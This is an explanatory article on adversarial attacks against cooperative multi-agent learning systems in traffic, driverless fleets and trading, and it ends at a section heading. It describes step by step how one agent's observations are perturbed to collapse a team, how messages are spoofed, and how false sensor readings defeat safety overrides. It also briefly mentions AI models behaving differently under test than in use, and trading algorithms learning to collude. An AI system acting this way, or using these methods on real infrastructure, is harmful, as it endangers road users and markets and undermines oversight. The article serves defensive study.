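# Adversarial manipulation of cooperative multi-agent learning systems in critical infrastructure

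## Cooperative learning systems and how their agents learn from one another

A cooperative multi-agent learning system is a group of computer programs that learn from experience to act together. Each program, called an agent, observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as how to drive one car or what speed limit to show on one sign. Engineers have deployed a few systems of many learning agents on public roads, and researchers have proposed many more. The agents are useful as a group because they depend on one another, but this dependence also means that an attacker who controls one agent, data feed or message channel may be able to mislead the other agents. This kind of interference is called adversarial manipulation.

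*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes security in multi-agent systems as non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe group. The paper is mostly about agents that run on large language models, but the point also applies to simpler cases, such as two cars at a junction.

Engineers disagree about how to protect these systems from manipulation. Some would attack the system themselves before releasing it. Others expect some attacks to succeed and would limit the damage while the system runs. A third group wants mathematical proof that no attack of a given size can do harm. Which approach is right depends a good deal on how the agents learn and from whom.

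### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try things and scoring the results. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards count for less because developers multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 due in two steps is worth 8.1 now.

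Many methods work through action values, or Q-values. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and then makes the best choices it can. An agent with accurate Q-values need only take the action with the highest one. The method known as Q-learning improves the estimates by a small correction after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

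Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction.

For example, a car might learn the value of choosing "go" at a junction without signals. Its developers award it 10 points for crossing safely and deduct 100 for a collision. Either result ends the exercise, so there are no later rewards to count. The estimated value of "go" starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first attempt ends in a collision, and the estimate falls to −10. On the second, the car crosses safely, and the estimate rises by a tenth of the distance between −10 and 10, to −8. After many thousands of attempts in a simulator, the estimate settles near the true average for that simulator's traffic. If real traffic differs, the estimate is wrong, and developers can't detect the error from the number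 alone.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) note in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that reward functions rarely capture every safety requirement, so a policy can earn a high reward and still behave dangerously.

### Several agents and one reward

Suppose now that one company owns both cars approaching the junction and trains them together. This is cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents act at the same time and receive one shared team reward. The team earns 10 points if exactly one car goes, loses 100 if both go and collide, and loses 1 for wasted time if both wait.

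The first car's best choice depends on the probability p that the second car goes. On average, going is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p and waiting is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, so going is better only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. The value a car learns for "go" is therefore partly a prediction of what its partner will do. If the partner always waited during training, the first car has learned to drive straight out, which was right under those conditions. If the partner's behaviour later changes, the same policy causes a crash, although nobody has touched the first car's software.

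Each car also sees only part of the scene, since a building may hide the crossing road or a lorry may block a sensor. Gross and colleagues formalise this by giving each agent its own partial observation, a selection of the features that describe the whole situation. Messages between agents are valuable because one agent may see what another cannot, and false messages are effective for the same reason.

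A shared reward gives every agent the same feedback, which encourages coordination but makes it hard to tell which agent caused the result. For example, if two cars that share a reward crash, both might lose 100 points, even if one of them behaved sensibly. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem.

One central program could steer all the cars, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of cars. If each car has two options, two cars have four possible joint actions and twenty cars have more than a million. Developers therefore often train the agents centrally, usually in a simulator, where one program can gather the experience of all of them. After training, each agent runs its policy separately, using its own observations.

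In the form of central training that Gross and colleagues test, all the agents share one network, which learns from everyone's experience. Other central designs add a network that scores the joint situation during training. Without central training, each agent trains its own network and treats its partners as part of the environment. Separate networks allow more specialisation but usually take longer to settle. Chelărescu (2021) explains in *Deception in Social Learning* that because the partners are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, and the theoretical guarantees for single-agent methods no longer hold.

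Teams can fail without any attacker. Gross and colleagues call it a coordination failure when every agent takes the best action by its own estimates and the group still does badly. At the junction, each car may have learned that the other one usually waits, so both go. The researchers look for warning signs in the Q-values, because agents that trained on one shared reward should value the same situation roughly equally. If one agent values its best action at 100 and its partner values its own at only 20, their expectations conflict and a coordination failure is more likely. Anyone investigating a suspected attack has to rule out this kind of failure. Most of the research uses small simulations or games such as StarCraft, where a coordination failure does no real harm.

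### Teams, rivals and mixed motives

A robotaxi fleet has one owner, who can give every car the same goal, inspect every policy and withdraw a bad one. Trading bots belong to many firms, each of which writes its own reward, normally some version of profit, and keeps its policy secret from the others.

Cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive settings differ mathematically in their rewards. In a cooperative team, all agents receive identical rewards. In pure competition, the rewards sum to zero, so one side gains what the other loses. A mixed-motive setting places no restriction on the rewards, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, the two cars at the junction might belong to different companies. If they collide, each loses 100 points, and if both wait, each loses 1. If only one goes, it keeps the 10 points and the other loses 1. Both companies want to avoid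 a collision, but each wants the other's car to wait. A car that bluffs the other into waiting therefore ends up 11 points better off than if it had given way, whereas in the team version it would gain nothing by misleading its partner.

Trading bots compete for the same trades, but they all profit from wide margins, at their customers' expense. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch financial regulator AFM, describes how an algorithm may learn that aggressive price cuts only provoke similar cuts from competitors, and so stop making them. Prices then stay higher than real competition would allow, without any agreement between the firms.

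The same system can be both cooperative and mixed-motive. The cars in a robotaxi fleet work as a team, but the fleet has a mixed-motive relationship with everyone else on the road, including rival fleets, and its owner has no control over how those other drivers behave.

### Two senses of social learning

The phrase "social learning" has two meanings in this literature, and they expose agents to different risks.

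In the older meaning, borrowed from the study of animals and people, an agent learns by watching others. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) found that reinforcement learning agents mostly do not learn this way unaided. This is because common training methods scale each adjustment of an agent's policy by the reward it has collected. For example, a novice that must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal before it receives any reward may see an expert open the door. The novice has collected no reward, so the adjustment is zero and it learns nothing from the demonstration.

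To solve this, the researchers gave the novice a second task, predicting its own next observation. An opening door is hard to predict, so watching the expert open one now produces a prediction error that the novice can learn from. The researchers combined this with an environment where exploring alone was risky, because agents had to visit a set of identical-looking tiles in the right order and received a penalty for each mistake. Novices trained this way learned to take cues from experts, and could do so again in unfamiliar environments with new experts.

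Social learning differs from standard imitation learning, in which a developer selects expert demonstrations and trains the agent to reproduce them. A social learner, as Ndousse and colleagues use the term, chooses which agents to follow and can stop following one that leads it to low rewards. This gives it some protection against bad examples, but only when the harm reduces its own reward.

In the second meaning, agents send each other rewards. Chelărescu uses the term for algorithms that let one agent reshape another's reward function. An incentive channel is the route by which the reward travels. At the mixed-motive junction, the car that goes first might hand over 4 of its 10 points. It keeps 6, the car that gave way ends with 3 instead of −1, and both have a reason to repeat the arrangement. Researchers developed such methods for situations where selfish behaviour leaves everyone worse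 off. The drawback is that the receiving agent has to trust the sender's judgement of what deserves a reward. Chelărescu also observes that most of the work assumes the agents are identical or very similar.

An agent that learns by imitation uses another agent's behaviour as evidence about which actions work, whereas an agent with an incentive channel lets the other agent change the rewards it uses to judge its actions.

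### What operators run in late 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, improves its large robotaxi fleet by training a common model on pooled data, not through either kind of social learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the driving software practises in a simulator by reinforcement learning. The outer loop starts from the fleet's real journeys. An automated evaluator, the Critic, flags poor driving in the records, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the simulator tests the result. Waymo sends a new version to the cars only after a safety review. By August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the fleet was adding millions of miles a week to this process. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*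 (2026) reported that the fleet was deployed in 15 US cities that month.

Waymo's cars learn from one another through the company's central training and testing, not by copying each other directly. An awkward moment in one city can therefore change how the whole fleet drives. Central training lets the company check what the cars learn from, but it also spreads any flaw it misses to many cars, so one unfamiliar situation can halt several at once. Other fleet owners may train theirs differently.

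In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data so that each detects more than its own sensors can. Waymo's two accounts list cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) on the car itself, along with detailed maps that the company updates continuously, but mention no live feed from another vehicle's sensors. The maps do carry some information between cars, since a vehicle that finds a new crosswalk or a closed lane can report it for the others. CNET's *Street Smarts* (2026) covered a pilot in five metropolitan areas that sends reports of potholes found by Waymo's cars to local road agencies and users of the navigation app Waze. Waymo does not describe live sharing on public roads that would let one car brake for a pedestrian whom only another car can see. This does not show whether other manufacturers use such sharing.

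The best-documented case of many learning agents working in public infrastructure is a highway near Nashville, Tennessee. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes 67 agents, one for each overhead sign position along 17 miles of Interstate 24, which took control of the speed limits on March 8, 2024. Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour. It has five inputs: the speed and density of traffic at its own radar sensor, the same two figures from the next upstream agent's sensor, and the limit that the next downstream agent has chosen to post.

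The researchers trained the policy in a simulator with eight agents on a seven-mile road, and all 67 agents use it. Fixed rules correct the policy's output where it would break a traffic-engineering requirement. Each agent has its own reward, so this is not quite a cooperative team as defined above. However, one term of that reward favours a smooth slowdown from sign to sign, which no agent can produce alone.

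The safety results are encouraging, but less so than they first appeared. Zhang and colleagues reported a preliminary 26% fall in the crash rate. The US Department of Transportation's later *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), using data up to the end of 2024, reports a 14% fall, from 18.4 crashes a month to 15.8 when the system was active. Both figures come from before-and-after comparisons, so other changes on the road may explain part of the fall. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports that the system made 70 million decisions in its first year.

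One of the fixed rules could spread a single error to other signs. When traffic is slowing, no sign may show a limit more than 10 miles per hour above that of the next sign downstream. If one sign wrongly drops to 30, the sign behind it can show at most 40, the next 50 and the one after that 60. The mistake therefore caps the limits on three more signs, over about a mile and a half. Another rule pulls a posted 30 back towards the measured speed of traffic, which would correct many such mistakes, but not those caused by a false radar reading, because the rule relies on the same radar.

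Researchers often study traffic signals, and much of this work is done only in simulation. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), for example, simulates traffic at nine junctions on a grid modelled on central Athens. Each junction is an agent, and all nine share the same policy.

Trading is harder to measure because firms guard their methods. In 2022, the Dutch regulator, the AFM, examined a sample of high-frequency trading firms for its *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. It found machine learning in wide use but no reinforcement learning. The models predicted prices, and other code decided what to do with the predictions. Some firms expected to adopt reinforcement learning soon. A reinforcement learning bot would learn which orders to place. Given the current order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, it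 might place a bid at the fifth-best price because that had contributed most to past profits. In a presentation for ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, Bagattini (2024) still described self-updating models as rare in practice.

More recent evidence suggests growth but doesn't show how much. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) counted 836 uses of AI among the firms that answered a survey in late 2025. Only 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. These numbers appear to undercount the industry, since only 8 respondents were Dutch and 10 German. They also cover every type of AI. Days before presenting them, ESMA had referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading. The AFM's 2026 study describes self-learning models both in executing large orders and in market making, which means continuously offering to buy and sell, but does not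 count the firms that use them.

At least one bank, RBC, openly uses reinforcement learning to trade in real markets. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes a trading platform that uses deep reinforcement learning to execute clients' orders and adjusts to market conditions in real time. Aiden was already live for shares when the bank announced plans to extend it to currencies and interest-rate products, according to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*. Nobody outside the trading firms can say with any confidence how much trading is done with reinforcement learning.

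For incentive channels, the remaining type, there is no deployment to describe, though some operator may have tried the idea without publishing it. On Interstate 24 the rewards come from a formula that the researchers wrote, and at Waymo they come from the company's simulator and Critic. Neither operator reports letting its agents reward one another. Chelărescu mentions self-driving cars as a possible use, but the working examples in that review are research algorithms.

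### Where an attacker could get in

How such a system learns and acts determines its attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can influence it. Five of these points matter most.

| Point of entry | What the attacker alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | What an agent senses | Radar readings on Interstate 24 |
| Actions of a participant | How one agent behaves among the others | A rival's orders in a market |
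| Messages | What agents pass to one another | The limit that the next sign intends to post |
| Rewards | The scores from which an agent learns | Points sent through an incentive channel (research only) |
| Shared model updates | The policy that many agents load | A new version of a fleet's driving software |

Attacks on these systems require very different amounts of access. An attacker would have to get past the owner's security to send a fleet a corrupted update, which would then affect every car that installed it. Influencing an agent through what it observes requires much less access, since anyone with a car can drive strangely next to a robotaxi and anyone with a brokerage account can place an order.

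The table also doesn't divide neatly into attacks on training and attacks on running systems, because a fleet that learns from its own journeys later trains on what it observes. Someone who stages the same odd manoeuvre in front of many robotaxis affects those cars at the time, and may also affect the next version of the model if the evaluator selects those episodes and the new behaviour passes the tests that follow.

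## The case for testing against an attacker before deployment

Some engineers want developers to attack their own system in a simulator before anyone depends on it. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues made this case for cooperative teams in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Researchers were already applying cooperative learning to traffic lights, self-driving cars and mobile-phone base stations. Lin and colleagues argued that because these uses involve critical infrastructure, developers must understand how such teams respond to manipulation before putting them into service. In their experiment with a computer game, a team that had won almost every game lost every game when one agent was fed false observations.

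A year later, Chelărescu extended the argument to agents that send each other rewards. The review says that infrastructure such as fleets of self-driving cars and market trading bots could benefit greatly from such methods, but that these systems are also attractive targets for cyber-attacks and that deploying them unsafely could do "catastrophic" damage. Chelărescu reasons partly from the 2020 experiment, in which the team trained centrally. Central training gives an attacker fewer openings than letting agents change one another's rewards, so if the centrally trained team is fragile, agents that send rewards may well be more so. This inference is loose, because the 2020 attack began after training had ended and did not change the agents' rewards.

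### The argument in steps

Neither paper sets the argument out formally. Written out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Operators will use teams of learning agents in critical infrastructure.
2. Some attackers will want to disrupt those teams and will be able to influence at least one agent.
3. Influencing one agent can be enough to make the whole team fail.
4. Ordinary testing, in which every agent works properly, does not reveal this weakness.
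5. Testing against a simulated attacker does reveal it, early enough for the developer to fix the system or hold it back.
6. Nobody should run critical infrastructure on a system without knowing how it fails under a plausible attack.

Developers should therefore test these systems against an attacker before deployment.

The last premise is a judgement about which risks are acceptable. The other five are empirical, and evidence could undermine any of them.

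Lin and colleagues supported their claim about infrastructure with three research papers, published between 2000 and 2018, and cited no working deployment. Their forecast has since come partly true, with learning agents on Interstate 24 and in at least one bank's trading. Incentive channels remain a research idea, so Chelărescu's version is still about a possible future. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) raises the concern again for vehicle fleets and energy systems, because coordination depends on every agent carrying out its assigned action, and a fault or an intruder may stop an agent from doing so.

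Researchers disagree more about what attackers can do. Lin and colleagues thought an intruder could realistically get into one machine in a distributed system without reaching the rest. Adam Gleave, a researcher at Berkeley, had trained simulated players to defeat others by behaving strangely. In MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*, Gleave said that attacks that add a little noise to an agent's input did not seem realistic. Gleave still warned that researchers were not evaluating policies comprehensively enough and that deploying them with these problems unsolved "could be very serious".

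Gleave objects that developers test image classifiers on new pictures but usually test a reinforcement learning policy in the environment where it trained. A cooperative team therefore meets the same well-behaved partners in the test as in training, which supports the premise that ordinary testing misses the weakness. *Online Security Learning* gives a mathematical reason to distrust good results. It constructs two one-step problems that produce identical public records under the same attack. In at least one of them, a learner can lose no reward while its "security regret", a measure of how far it falls short on security, grows steadily with the number of episodes.

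Testing before release also gives the defender an advantage, because developers have access to the policy's inner workings and a simulator. They can run a stronger attack than most outsiders could, thousands of times, without hurting anyone. But attack tests don't replace other tests. Gross and colleagues observe that earlier work on testing cooperative teams concentrated on attacks and so neglected failures that occur without any interference.

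### How the 2020 attack worked

Lin and colleagues used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which armies fight in real time. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) had turned the game into a standard test for cooperative learning, with 14 combat scenarios in which the agents act separately and each sees only part of the battlefield. Lin and colleagues chose a scenario in which each side had two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. A separate agent controlled each unit on the learning side.

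These agents had trained with QMIX, a method that breaks the team's value down into a part for each agent. Every agent has its own network, which estimates Q-values from what that agent has observed. During training, a further network, the mixing network, takes the Q-value of each agent's chosen action, along with the full state of the game s, and estimates the reward the team will collect:

Q_total = f(Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, Q₄, Q₅; s)

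QMIX requires that f never falls when one agent's Q-value rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own highest-valued action, and the five choices together give the highest Q_total. The agents do not need the mixing network after training.

The attacker could alter the observations of one Stalker and nothing else. The first step of the attack was to learn what that Stalker should do to hurt its team most. The other four agents had finished learning, so the attacker could treat them as part of the environment. This left an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for a single agent, except that the aim was to make the team's total reward as small as possible:

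minimise R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R_t is the team's reward at step t. This is a black-box attack, which needs no knowledge of the victim network's internals. The attacker only has to play many games and record the results.

The second step altered the Stalker's observation so that it would choose the harmful action itself. The observation was a list of 96 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The attacker calculated how a small change to each pair of numbers would affect the Q-values, then changed the pair that did most to raise the harmful action's Q-value and lower the others. It repeated this until the harmful action had the highest Q-value, trying larger changes if small ones failed. Changing one number at a time worked badly because a single number, such as the Stalker's health, tends to move all the Q-values in the same direction. This step was a white-box attack because the calculation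 requires the victim's network, though later attacks on learning agents need much less access.

Some harmful actions are hard to induce because the victim values them far below the action it prefers. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the attacker's policy with a penalty that grew with the square of this difference in value. The penalty encouraged the attacker to save hard-to-induce actions for moments when they would do the most damage.

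To measure the first step separately, the researchers controlled the Stalker directly and played 500 games with each way of choosing its actions.

| How the attacker chose the Stalker's actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest value according to the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest value according to the Stalker's own network | 10.52 | 1.00% |
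| Learned policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned policy with the penalty | 9.35 | 0% |

The full attack, which only altered observations, did almost as much harm as direct control. It cut the team's reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate to zero. The paper's abstract gives the win rate without an attack as 98.9%, slightly below the figure in the table. The team still scored 9.4 because winning is only part of the reward. *Shapley Machine* (2025) explains that agents in this test earn points for damage, 10 more for each enemy defeated and 200 for victory, and that the total is scaled to a maximum of 20.

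The average change to an observation was 8.3 in L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. Spread evenly over 96 numbers, that would be less than 0.09 each. However, the method concentrates its changes on selected pairs, and 8.3 is enough to move four numbers from one end of their range to the other. Whether a monitor would detect the attack depends on which numbers change, and Lin and colleagues did not test a monitor.

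Simpler ways of altering the observations did less damage. A standard method that makes the victim's preferred action look worse, without aiming for a particular replacement, left the team winning 28.7% of its games, a weaker result than forcing the Stalker to act at random. A version that aimed for the Stalker's lowest-valued action reduced wins to 7.33%, but needed changes averaging 20.4. The learned policy was less effective when the attacker could change the observation only in fixed steps of 0.1. The team still won 83% of games against it, compared with 2% when the attacker aimed for the Stalker's lowest-valued action. Adding the penalty reduced the 83% only to 81%.

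### Why the worst action for one agent is not the worst for its team

Forcing the action with the lowest Q-value is not a reliable substitute for the first step, because a Q-value assumes good decisions afterwards, and an attacker who keeps control can make sure that bad ones follow.

In the junction example, a collision loses the team 100 points. Suppose an approaching car can stop early or creep forward. Its network assigns stopping early a value of 3, because of the delay, and creeping forward a value of 8, because the car can still brake if another one appears. An attacker who forces the lowest-valued action makes the car stop early, which wastes a little time. An attacker who plans ahead lets the car creep forward, then forces it to go just as its partner enters the junction. With a discount factor of 0.9, that collision one step later is worth −90. The most damaging plan therefore begins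 with creeping forward, the action the network rates highest.

The mixing network does not solve this problem, although it estimates the whole team's reward. Lin and colleagues explain that it learns on the assumption that all agents choose their best actions, so its estimates become unreliable when one misbehaves.

In replays of the games, when the attacker forced the lowest-valued actions, according to either network, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there, often as the only survivor of its team. When the attacker used the learned policy, the Stalker hid until its team was nearly beaten and then approached the enemy, usually backing away again before it died. Sometimes it lured teammates with it. This extra harm lowered the reward by about one point but hardly affected the win rate, which was already 1%.

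### Whether cooperation makes a team fragile

Lin and colleagues also hypothesized more broadly that the cooperation that lets a team outperform separate agents makes it more vulnerable when one member fails. Their experiment cannot test this. A test would need to apply the same attack to a team whose members depend less on each other, or compare the attack with simply losing an agent, and the paper reports neither.

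One of the weaker attacks, though, happens to come close to removing an agent, because a Stalker that walks away and hides leaves four units fighting five. The team then won 1% of its games, and its reward fell by 9.5 points, about 90% of the drop under the most damaging policy. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from losing one fighter in an even battle. Five units that ignored each other might have lost in the same way.

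Nobody has established whether a given StarCraft scenario requires cooperation, as Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) note in *Certifying cooperation*. They cite earlier studies in which methods without joint reasoning matched or beat methods like QMIX, and in which a policy that saw only the elapsed time still won some games. Their own experiments used a grid world where agents block lasers so that others can pass, and where the researchers could prove which layouts required such help. On unseen layouts, trained teams succeeded up to 79% of the time when agents could manage without help, but at most 0.4% of the time when they needed it. A high team reward is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to depend on one another.

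Later work supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which a team is fragile if nobody takes over a failed member's work or can check what it reports. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which two QMIX agents had to press two buttons on a grid. Each learned to press the button nearer to it. When one agent froze, the other pressed its own button and then wandered until time ran out. It could have pressed both, as an agent trained with occasional failures did. The researchers blamed "excessive reliance on cooperation", although neither agent in the first pair had ever had a reason to learn the other's job.

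Zhao and colleagues then tested QMIX teams in StarCraft, giving each agent a fixed chance of acting at random for a whole game. They used two scenarios with evenly matched sides and designed two others that gave the learning team strength to spare. Their win rates mix games with and without a failure, but a rough calculation can separate them. If each of n agents fails independently with probability α, the overall win rate is

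W(α) = (1 − α)ⁿ × w₀ + [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] × w₁

where w₀ is the win rate in games without a failure and w₁ is the rate in games with at least one. The results at failure rates of 1% and 10% give two equations, which yield the estimates in the last column.

| Scenario | Wins at 1% failure rate | Wins at 10% failure rate | Estimated wins when an agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 85.3% | 43.6% | about 7% |
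| Even: 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0% | 56.9% | about 26% |
| Spare strength: 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1% | 71.6% | about 52% |
| Spare strength: 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6% | 68.6% | about 51% |

These estimates treat one failure and several as equally harmful, and results varied widely between training runs, especially for the team of three. Even so, the 7% in the symmetrical battle is similar to the 3.4% that Lin and colleagues found with one agent acting at random. Teams with spare capacity still won about half their games, and that capacity seems to explain much of the difference.

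A misbehaving agent can also disrupt its neighbours. In one replay that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent acting at random confused a working teammate, which then stopped making sensible choices too. Training with failures reduced the damage. At the 10% failure rate, their best training method raised the win rate in all four scenarios, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Some of the fragility therefore comes from how the agents trained, and a developer can reduce it without giving up cooperation.

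The clearest comparison between agents that depend more and less on their partners comes from *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested nine agents that searched for food and ten that managed stocks of goods. In both tasks, the agents did much better when they shared what they observed. The researchers then let an attacker replace some of the messages reaching one agent and learn which false messages hurt it most. Under strong attacks, that agent sometimes did worse than one that had never received messages.

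The harm false messages do to a team depends partly on how evenly the team spreads its communication across channels. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025), a team that normally won 81.2% of its games won only 27.8% under a learned attack on its messages. After further training to spread its messages more evenly, it won 60.4% against the same attack.

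Conventional systems also have this weakness. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2017) examined three non-learning controllers for vehicles that follow one another closely by exchanging data. An attacker could easily disrupt all three by jamming the signal or injecting false data, although some were much more resilient than others.

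Dependence can also make a group sturdier when nobody is lying. In *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2021) trained groups in three simulated worlds and then changed the surroundings at random, for instance by adding walls or moving the resources. After the largest changes in all three worlds, all four kinds of communicating group kept a bigger share of their earlier reward than the silent groups. In the most striking case, the communicating group kept 27% and the silent group kept 6%. The agents went on learning after the change, and honest reports from others helped them adapt. There was no attacker, so these results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues.

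Teammates can learn to protect an agent under attack. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe how StarCraft units move to heal or guard a unit that an attacker has disrupted. The paper's attack exploits this response by disrupting one agent, calculating which teammates' Q-values would change most as a result, and attacking those teammates over the following steps. Teams trained to withstand separate attacks on single agents were highly vulnerable to this sequence.

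In the largest study of the question, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments with three training methods, though not with QMIX. The simulators included some built from real traffic and power-grid data. Under mild disturbances, teams that earned the most reward when undisturbed also tended to hold up best, the opposite of what the fragility hypothesis suggests. The link weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Because the study measured cooperation by reward, it could not distinguish teams whose agents relied heavily on each other from teams of individually capable agents.

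The paper found that giving all agents the same network, as the Interstate 24 signs do, often made teams less robust. The researchers suggest that agents in different parts of a traffic system or power grid need different strategies, though they still recommend a shared network for agents that are alike. They also found that how well a team withstood small disturbances to every agent did not predict how it would cope with a larger disturbance to just one. A developer who tests only with slight noise on every sensor may therefore learn little about what an intruder could do with a single agent.

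## The case for limiting the damage while the system runs

Developers can test only for attacks that a person or a search program has come up with. The StarCraft teams trained to withstand separate attacks on single agents, for instance, were still highly vulnerable to a planned sequence of them. Some engineers therefore assume that an attack will eventually get through, and rely on limits outside the learned policy. These limits restrict what an agent can do whatever its network outputs, so designers don't have to predict how an attacker might manipulate the network.

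Clean test results cannot rule out a successful attack. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios and sees no failures. If each scenario had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But that rate applies only to randomly chosen scenarios, and an attacker who finds one that fails can stage it repeatedly.

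### Who argues for limits

In finance, the case has been made by Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to UK financial stability. Hall (2024), in the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, warned that AI traders could make markets brittle and highly correlated. Global Trading's news report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, quotes Hall as saying that trading algorithms need "internal stop limits and external human oversight, including a kill switch". An internal stop limit makes a program stop trading when it passes a set point, such as a maximum loss. A kill switch lets a person shut the program down from outside. Hall was giving a personal view and called the concerns largely hypothetical at the time.

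Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has extended the idea from single firms to the whole market. In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden presented this as a question for study and suggested no threshold for a halt. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of herding, in which many agents make the same trades at once, to find out which features of an agent's design encourage herding. The simulated traders run on large language models, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning bots.

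Breeden also pointed to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, which is another reason not to rely on testing alone. Breeden said trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

Hall returned to the subject on November 11, 2026, in a speech titled *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity, the supply of ready buyers and sellers. Studies of trading algorithms that learn to coordinate are relevant to the risk of collusion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks after the speech, says recent incidents have illustrated how hard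 it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

These warnings about trading are mostly about faults and herding, not attackers. The argument also applies to attacks, because a limit that stops a program after a given loss works the same way whatever caused the loss.

Road engineers have expressed this view mainly through what they build. The Interstate 24 signs have fixed rules that correct the learned policy, and Waymo's cars have a standard procedure for traffic signals that have lost power. The trading firms that the Dutch regulator examined in 2022 had a similar design, in which separate code acted on the learned models' predictions.

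### Overriding an unsafe action

An override checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a fixed rule. One such rule is a minimum following distance, which keeps a car far enough back to stop safely even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

d = v × t + v² / (2b) − u² / (2c)

The following car travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes at rate b. The car in front travels at speed u and brakes at rate c. The following car covers v × t + v² / (2b) metres before it stops, and the car in front covers u² / (2c).

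Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. The following car reacts in half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second, while the car in front can slow by 8. The following car then needs 43.3 metres to stop and the car in front needs 25, so the minimum distance is 18.3 metres. If the policy tries to close the gap to 15 metres, the override brakes instead, whether the policy itself is flawed or an attacker has misled it.

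This rule depends on accurate measurements. Suppose an attacker makes the car in front appear to travel at 20 metres per second when its real speed is 12. The correct minimum distance is about 34 metres, but the override still allows 18.3. If the car in front brakes hard, the following car hits it at nearly 14 metres per second, or 31 miles per hour. The Interstate 24 signs have the same weakness because their correcting rule uses the same radar as the policy. If the override had a separate sensor, the attacker would have to falsify the readings of both.

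An attacker can also exploit an override that works as intended. For example, anyone who repeatedly cuts in front of a robotaxi makes it fall back to restore the gap, which slows the traffic behind it.

### Frozen policies, safe stops and human help

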